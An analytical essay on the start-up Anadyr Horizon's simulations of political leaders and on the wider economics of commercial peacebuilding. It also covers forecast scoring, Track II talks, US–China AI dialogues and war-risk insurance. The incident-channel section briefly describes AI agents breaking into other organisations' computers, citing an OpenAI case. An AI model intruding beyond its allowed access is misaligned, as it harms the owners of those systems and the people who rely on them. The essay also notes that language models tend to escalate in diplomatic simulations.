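Anadyr Horizon, a New York start-up founded in 2024, sells simulations of how political leaders might act in a crisis. Its founders had run crisis exercises for generals and ambassadors at Harvard, and they hoped software could warn of a war early enough for somebody to stop it. Preventing a war is a public good, but a forecast doesn't have to be one, because the company can keep it from people who don't pay.

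### How great-power war adds to existential risk

Great powers, such as the United States, China and Russia, are states with worldwide interests and the military strength to defend them. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives about a one-in-three chance that two great powers will fight before 2050. It puts the chance of war directly causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05 and 2 per cent.

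The range is wide because the evidence is poor. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a statistical model to wars since 1816. Half of them killed 8,000 soldiers or fewer, while the Second World War killed almost 17 million. His model implies that any given war has at least a one-in-3,300 chance of growing until it kills everyone, so 50 wars in a century would carry a 1.5 per cent risk of extinction. 80,000 Hours considers that too high, because the model extrapolates to a war more than 100 times larger than any in the data.

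Great powers can also increase existential risk without fighting. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, apparently in part because officials thought the Americans were cheating. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, traced five routes from great-power tension to catastrophe. Its *Great power conflict report* attributes most of the risk to failures of cooperation and to new technologies such as advanced AI. These estimates are subjective, but if they are right, a company that only warned governments about invasions would miss most of the danger.

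### Simulated leaders

Anadyr's platform, North Star, turns a question about a crisis into a probability in four steps:

1. Anadyr builds a model of how each leader behaves, using books and other data.
2. The customer describes a crisis or a decision.
3. The simulated leaders react to it, and then to one another.
4. The software repeats the exercise thousands of times. The share of runs that end in a particular outcome becomes its forecast.

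In a demonstration, Anadyr simulated a no-fly zone over Ukraine and estimated a 60 per cent chance that Russia would escalate. If 3,000 of 5,000 runs ended in escalation, the margin of error from random variation would be only about 1.4 percentage points. But that margin doesn't account for errors in the simulation itself. If the simulated Putin is more cautious than the real one, another 5,000 runs will repeat the same mistake. No one can check the 60 per cent estimate unless countries actually impose a no-fly zone.

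Many runs also cost a lot of money. As an invented example, suppose a large language model plays each of 12 leaders, every leader makes 40 decisions, and each decision uses 10,000 tokens. At $2 per million tokens, one run would cost $9.60 and 5,000 runs would cost $48,000. A company with costs like these needs customers with large budgets.

### From governments to banks

Anadyr raised $3.3 million in October 2025 from AIN Ventures, B Ventures Group, Collide Capital and Commonweal Ventures, according to Preqin's *Anadyr Horizon Inc*. Paying ten people $200,000 a year each would use up that money in about 20 months, leaving nothing for computing. Anadyr sells subscriptions and individual projects to government agencies, defence contractors and multinational companies.

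The founders didn't originally plan to sell to companies. According to Startups Magazine's *How any company can become a peace tech startup*, an investor's account, somebody asked them whether they could run simulations for companies too, and they realised that banks could use the same platform to see how a crisis might affect their investments. The investor also suggests that a chip maker such as Nvidia could use it to study competitors, which might be a good business but has nothing to do with war.

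In May 2026 Anadyr launched Red Horizon, a more expensive subscription with unlimited access to North Star and help interpreting the results. At launch, only a limited set of government and business clients could subscribe. Harvard's Davis Center for Russian and Eurasian Studies describes Red Horizon's original form, a training exercise at the university for people who have to make decisions in a crisis.

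### Whether the forecasts are any good

Anadyr Horizon says that its system predicted the main steps in Russia's escalation against Ukraine 75 days before the 2022 invasion. But the company was founded two years after the invasion, and the investor attributes the prediction to earlier exercises that the founders ran with human players. The prediction would date from 11 December 2021, about a week after The Washington Post reported that American intelligence expected a Russian offensive involving up to 175,000 troops. Without the original forecast and its probability, nobody can tell whether the exercise added anything to what newspapers had already reported.

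Anadyr's press release also wrongly calls the company's chief scientist, Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a co-recipient of the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work at a Canadian neutrino observatory. The 2015 prize went to Takaaki Kajita and to Arthur McDonald, who led the observatory's large research team. The error doesn't show whether North Star is accurate, but it is a reason to ask for evidence of the release's other claims.

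The company also claims to have predicted a "black swan" seizure of a ship off Cuba a few days before it happened. BriefGlance's *AI's Crystal Ball* (2026) links the seizure to a series of American interceptions of oil tankers bound for Cuba. If the forecast came after the first few, predicting another was not very impressive.

A more informative case came in June 2026, when the United States and Iran announced a deal to stop their war. Anadyr's chief executive, Arvid Bell, and one of its advisers, William Usher, wrote in The Cipher Brief that they had reviewed simulations of hundreds of ways the confrontation might develop, and that lasting, comprehensive ceasefires were rare. They suggested that the two sides might have made secret concessions or changed their priorities, or that the deal might only be a way of managing the conflict.

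Bell and Usher deserve credit for discussing a surprise in public. However, they gave no probability, so nobody can score the forecast, and each of their explanations is rather generous to the simulations. CSIS's *The United States and Iran Announce a Deal to End the War* describes a 60-day ceasefire and a plan for further talks, which isn't clearly the lasting settlement that had seemed unlikely in the simulations.

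Nobody appears to have published an independent test of North Star. The closest evidence comes from a war game in which NATO defence attachés faced an ordinary AI model playing Russia in an Arctic crisis. The researchers gave the model some preparation and told it how much weight to give each of Russia's priorities. *Playing the Adversary* (National Security Institute, 2026) reports that the model behaved coherently and put realistic pressure on the players, such as economic coercion and deniable attacks. It was weaker at representing leaders' psychology and volatile personal decisions. Anadyr claims its strength is simulating how leaders behave, so North Star may do better, but Anadyr needs to show this.

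Simulated leaders may also be biased towards war. BriefGlance cites a 2024 study in which language models tended to escalate in diplomatic simulations. A system with this bias would sometimes look accurate because it would predict most of the wars that happened, but it would also predict many that didn't.

One way to test for this is the Brier score, which is

(p − o)²

for each forecast, where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 60 per cent forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. One success therefore shows very little. Anadyr would need to record hundreds of forecasts in advance and beat a simple rule, such as assuming that each country will be as violent next year as it was last year.

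That rule is hard to beat. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, two economists who publish free monthly forecasts of conflict, have found that a country's recent violence predicts its future violence well. Predicting the first outbreak in a peaceful country is much harder, though prevention would be most useful there. Suppose 150 countries are at peace and 1 per cent of them start a war each year. A system that caught 80 per cent of those wars, and gave a false alarm for 10 per cent of the other countries, would issue about 16 warnings a year, of which only about one would be right.

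Wars between great powers are rarer still. At the historical rate of two a century, a forecaster might wait 50 years for one case. Anadyr could build a track record by forecasting smaller events, such as troop movements and sanctions, but skill at predicting those may not carry over to the decisions that start a world war.

### Why peace has so few customers

Preventing a war benefits whole populations, whether or not they pay for it, so Anadyr would face a free-rider problem even if its forecasts were perfect. It can avoid this by selling forecasts to customers with money at stake. A bank with $2 billion of Taiwanese shares might pay $500,000 for an early warning, but it would use the warning to sell the shares, which passes the loss to another investor and leaves the war just as likely. Governments have a stronger reason to pay for prevention because they have to fight the war or live with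 its effects, though they will give little weight to the benefit to foreigners.

A seller would also struggle to show that its product had worked. If Anadyr warned a government of a 60 per cent chance of war, the government changed course and no war followed, the warning might have prevented a war, but peace might also have held without it, as the forecast gave a 40 per cent chance of that. If a product reduced the chance that a crisis led to war from 3 per cent to 2 per cent, researchers would need to compare about 3,800 crises in which it was used with 3,800 in which it wasn't to detect the difference reliably. Anadyr can prove its forecasting skill with enough scored predictions, but it can't realistically prove that it has prevented a great-power war.

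Mediation would be a more direct service than forecasting. It requires secrecy, because politicians who explore a concession in public may lose office or have to withdraw it. A company can sign a confidentiality agreement, and it already has reasons to protect its clients' secrets. Neutrality is harder for Anadyr. Bell has designed simulations for the US Navy SEALs and the State Department. Usher spent 32 years at the CIA, according to The Cipher Brief's *Dr. Arvid Bell*. This experience helps the company sell forecasts in Washington, but it also gives Beijing or Tehran good reason to refuse Anadyr as a mediator. The company could give up American government work, but it would lose some of its most likely customers. A new firm in a neutral country would have a better chance of being accepted if both sides trusted its owners and paid it equally.

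Even a trusted mediator can't commit a state to anything. On 27 February 2026 Oman's foreign minister announced that Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium and to accept full inspection. Talks were to resume on 2 March, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, as Just Security recounts. Oman is a state with diplomats and access to both sides, and it still could not hold them to the talks. A company can draft an agreement or help an official mediator prepare, but it can't bind governments either. American firms must also comply with the Logan Act of 1799, which makes some unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments a crime.

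A forecast can also be useful to someone with no interest in peace. A hedge fund that expects a war can bet on the price of oil. A military planner might learn that a no-fly zone has a 60 per cent chance of provoking Russia but a missile delivery only 15 per cent, and decide that the missiles are worth the risk. A forecast can still favour peace if the planner had underestimated the danger. Anadyr could write contracts that forbid certain uses, but they would be hard to enforce once a customer had read the forecast. Refusing some customers would reduce its revenue, and defence contractors are already among its clients, so it faces the same pressure as the makers of safety tools to offer whatever sells.

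Publishing a forecast could also make war more likely. If Anadyr announced that a country would probably attack its neighbour within a month, the neighbour might mobilise, and the first country might respond by striking early. Both governments could also run simulations of each other and treat the results as evidence of hostile plans. Anadyr can limit this danger by warning its customers privately, but if only one side can afford the warning, secrecy may help that side prepare for war. Private forecasts also don't help the company build a public track record.

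Anadyr could address the last problem at fairly low cost by depositing dated forecasts with a university, which would keep them sealed until a fixed date and then publish and score all of them. Outsiders could see how accurate the company's forecasts were without learning of its warnings during a crisis. The university would have to receive every forecast of a given kind, so that Anadyr couldn't leave out its failures.

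### Who gets the $103

Advocates of commercial peacebuilding can point to very large estimated returns. In *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*, Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024) simulated what happens when governments act before violence breaks out. Each dollar spent on prevention saved $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence and up to $103 in countries with it. The $103 figure has become the headline, but it is the top of a range and comes from a model rather than from comparing countries that did and didn't spend the money. The study is an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, and its views are the authors' own.

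The study's conditions matter even more for Anadyr. In it, prevention means policies such as keeping the economy stable and strengthening state institutions. ONE Data gives more accountable government, jobs and better public services as examples. The IMF's *How Sound Economic Policy Can Help Prevent Conflict* (2025) does recommend early-warning systems, but a forecast alone doesn't create jobs or improve public services. We therefore can't use the study to estimate the return on a dollar spent on North Star. It also doesn't cover nuclear-armed great powers, whose wars have different causes.

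Older estimates are lower. The Copenhagen Consensus Center reports a calculation that spending $56 billion over four years on early warning, peacekeeping, sanctions and aid would bring at least $606 billion in benefits. That is about $11 per dollar, which is still an excellent return if the calculation is right.

Almost none of the benefit of preventing a conflict would reach a company, because it consists mostly of losses that don't happen: people stay alive, factories keep running, and foreign governments don't have to send aid. Suppose a company paid for the prevention and somehow kept 2.2 per cent of the benefit, the average share that Nordhaus found for innovators. For each dollar spent, it would collect $2.27 at the top of the range, 57 cents at the bottom, and 24 cents under the older estimate.

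The investor's article makes a similar leap when it treats the $19 trillion annual cost of violent conflict as a business opportunity. Totals of that size include countries' spending on their own armies and police, so much of the money already goes to people who would be competitors rather than customers.

### Money for peace and money for weapons

Peace tech is technology sold or given away to prevent, predict or settle violent conflict. Brian Abrams, the founder of B Ventures, wants it to have commercial value too, according to 0100conferences' *Peace Tech*. After investing in Israeli cybersecurity, he concluded that technology could serve peace as well as defence. B Ventures completed the first round of fundraising for its fund in 2024, and The Trebuchet's *B Ventures* reports his promise of top returns and a slightly less violent world.

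Another start-up, Project Didi in Israel, tries to identify when two sides are ready to make a deal. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) reports that Didi trained a language model on texts from the years before the Good Friday Agreement, which ended most of the fighting in Northern Ireland, and then began adapting it to the war in Gaza. One successful peace process is very little to learn from. Didi's method would need to distinguish the months before the agreement from the many earlier months when talks failed, and then do the same for another war in another language.

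Defence companies attract far more money. Venture investors put $12.3 billion into them in roughly the first half of 2026, according to a PitchBook count reported by the Financial Times. That is more than 3,700 times Anadyr's 2025 funding round. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it is between a whole industry and one small company, but the difference in demand is real. A defence ministry has a budget for drones, can inspect the ones it buys, and will need more when they wear out. Few governments have a comparable budget for preventing wars.

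Some defence spending may prevent wars too, because a state that can defend itself is a less tempting target. But a rival may respond by building up its own weapons, leaving both sides less secure. Peace tech may also compete with government agencies as well as industry. *Snow Globe* (2025), published by the CIA, describes an AI system that can play open-ended war games with people or on its own. If intelligence agencies can build or commission such tools themselves, Anadyr's counterfactual impact is smaller than it hopes, though it might still model particular leaders' thinking better.

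### How donors pay for talks

Track II diplomacy consists of unofficial talks between experts or former officials of states in dispute. Donors pay for much of it. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* lists grants that it made or advised on, including:

- $200,000 for American and Chinese experts to discuss nuclear risks
- $100,000 for the Brookings Institution's talks with China on AI
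- €115,000 for a US–China session on AI and biological risks

Dialogues between Americans, Chinese and Russians were also part of two larger projects, worth $2.4 million and $3 million. A session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, so the $3.3 million that Anadyr raised would pay for 11 to 33 sessions.

Talks can help by correcting mistakes about the other side. At the nuclear dialogue, Chinese delegates said their country wouldn't make nuclear threats over Taiwan, according to Reuters. An American official can check this against intelligence and what other Chinese experts say, rather than simply believing it. The seating also shows whom others defer to, and those people may matter in the next official negotiation. Participants usually brief their governments afterwards, as both sides know.

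Experts can also solve a technical problem before diplomats meet. During the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments disagreed about how to tell a secret nuclear test from an earthquake, and the Soviets objected to foreign inspectors. American and Soviet scientists who met through the Pugwash Conferences suggested sealed seismic detectors instead. The governments never used them, but American officials credited the proposal with moving forward the talks that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

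Founders Pledge thinks the strongest argument for a dialogue is that it can put a danger in front of senior people in both countries at once. Busy officials rarely have time for a danger that is five years away, and foreign donors can't easily fund campaigns in China. But either government may see the talks as an attempt to influence it, so Founders Pledge would ideally like the money to come from neutral countries. A company looking for a commercial return would raise the same suspicion, and would also have to explain what it expected to get for its money.

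Evidence that the talks work is weak. One attempt to measure their effect found that official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompanied it. Founders Pledge doesn't put much weight on that number, because organisers may choose disputes that were easier to settle. Organisers also have an interest in claiming credit for treaties. Founders Pledge mentions the theory that Henry Kissinger got the idea of playing China against the Soviet Union partly from contacts at Pugwash, but thinks he could well have reached it without them.

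Donors can fund this work without proof because the stakes are so large. Using the $10 million value of a life from the earlier example, a $200,000 session would be worth its cost to Americans if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 17 billion. No study could detect an effect that small. Such a low threshold is suspiciously easy to meet, and a badly run session could raise the risk by the same amount. Donors therefore have to judge proposals by ordinary signs, such as whether the participants can reach decision-makers and whether the same people will meet again. These signs would hardly help a venture investor value a company.

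### From scientists' talks to an official channel

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists. Founders Pledge recommends that donors support FAR.AI, a nonprofit that organises the dialogues. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, the scientists agreed on red lines for AI development, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Their statement was not binding, but it showed officials in both countries that some of their own experts wanted the same limits.

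In September 2026 the two governments went further. After President Trump met President Xi, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. Reuters reported that Washington's name for the dialogue was the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Years of unofficial talks may have made the agreement easier to reach. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, for example, had already worked on shared definitions of terms such as "autonomy". But there is no good evidence that any particular unofficial talks caused the agreement.

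An incident channel could help in a way that no private forecast can. Suppose AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Chinese government would need to know quickly whether the American government had ordered the attack. Anadyr could estimate the probability that it had, but an American official could explain what had happened, offer evidence and promise to stop the attack. The channel would still fail if officials didn't answer, or if their counterparts didn't believe them.

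### Narrower things to sell

A peace bond raises money from investors for work meant to reduce conflict. In the simplest version, a government or development bank borrows the money and repays it whatever happens, so investors take no extra risk and have no special reason to care about peace. Interpeace, a peacebuilding organisation in Geneva, has been developing standards for judging whether such investments support peace.

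Other designs would pay investors according to the result. The nearest precedent is a bond that the International Committee of the Red Cross launched in 2017 to build and run rehabilitation centres for disabled people in Mali, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Governments and a foundation agreed to repay investors, who would earn more if the centres treated patients efficiently and could lose part of their money if they didn't. Such bonds suit conflict prevention much less well. Auditors can count patients, but they would find it harder to tell whether a project had kept the peace. Suppose investors put in $10 million and receive $12 million if a region stays peaceful for five years, or nothing if it doesn't. If the chance of peace was already 80 per cent, they could expect $9.6 million back even if their project had no effect. An armed group might also threaten to break the peace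 unless it received a share of the money.

War-risk insurance has a clearer customer. After Russia withdrew in July 2023 from the agreement protecting Ukrainian grain exports, ships continued to sail through a corridor along the coast. That November the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, the Lloyd's market and the Ukrainian government launched a scheme called Unity. It covered each ship for up to $50 million of damage and another $50 million of liabilities, with Ukrainian state banks supporting part of the risk. At a rate of 1 per cent, insuring a $20 million vessel for a voyage would cost $200,000, or $4 a tonne on a cargo of 50,000 tonnes of grain. Shipowners can't free ride, because they get no payout if an uninsured ship hits a mine.

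Unity helped keep food moving and money coming into Ukraine. It couldn't make Russia stop the war, and cheaper insurance depended on Ukraine's ability to protect the route as well as on the insurers' terms. Its contribution to reducing existential risk was probably very small. No insurer could offer similar protection against a full nuclear war, for the same reasons that insurers can't cover other extreme catastrophes.

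Governments and political movements will also pay for diplomatic advice. Carne Ross, a British diplomat who resigned over the Iraq war, founded Independent Diplomat in 2004 to help clients that lacked experienced diplomats. Its clients have included Kosovo, Somaliland and the Marshall Islands. An adviser can sell this service without claiming to have prevented a war, because the client can tell whether its speech was well drafted or the adviser got it a meeting. Yet Independent Diplomat is a nonprofit. The clients that most need its help often have little money, so it charges according to what they can afford and relies on grants for much of the rest. A for-profit rival would earn more by advising the great powers, which already have thousands of diplomats and would be paying for help in advancing their own interests.
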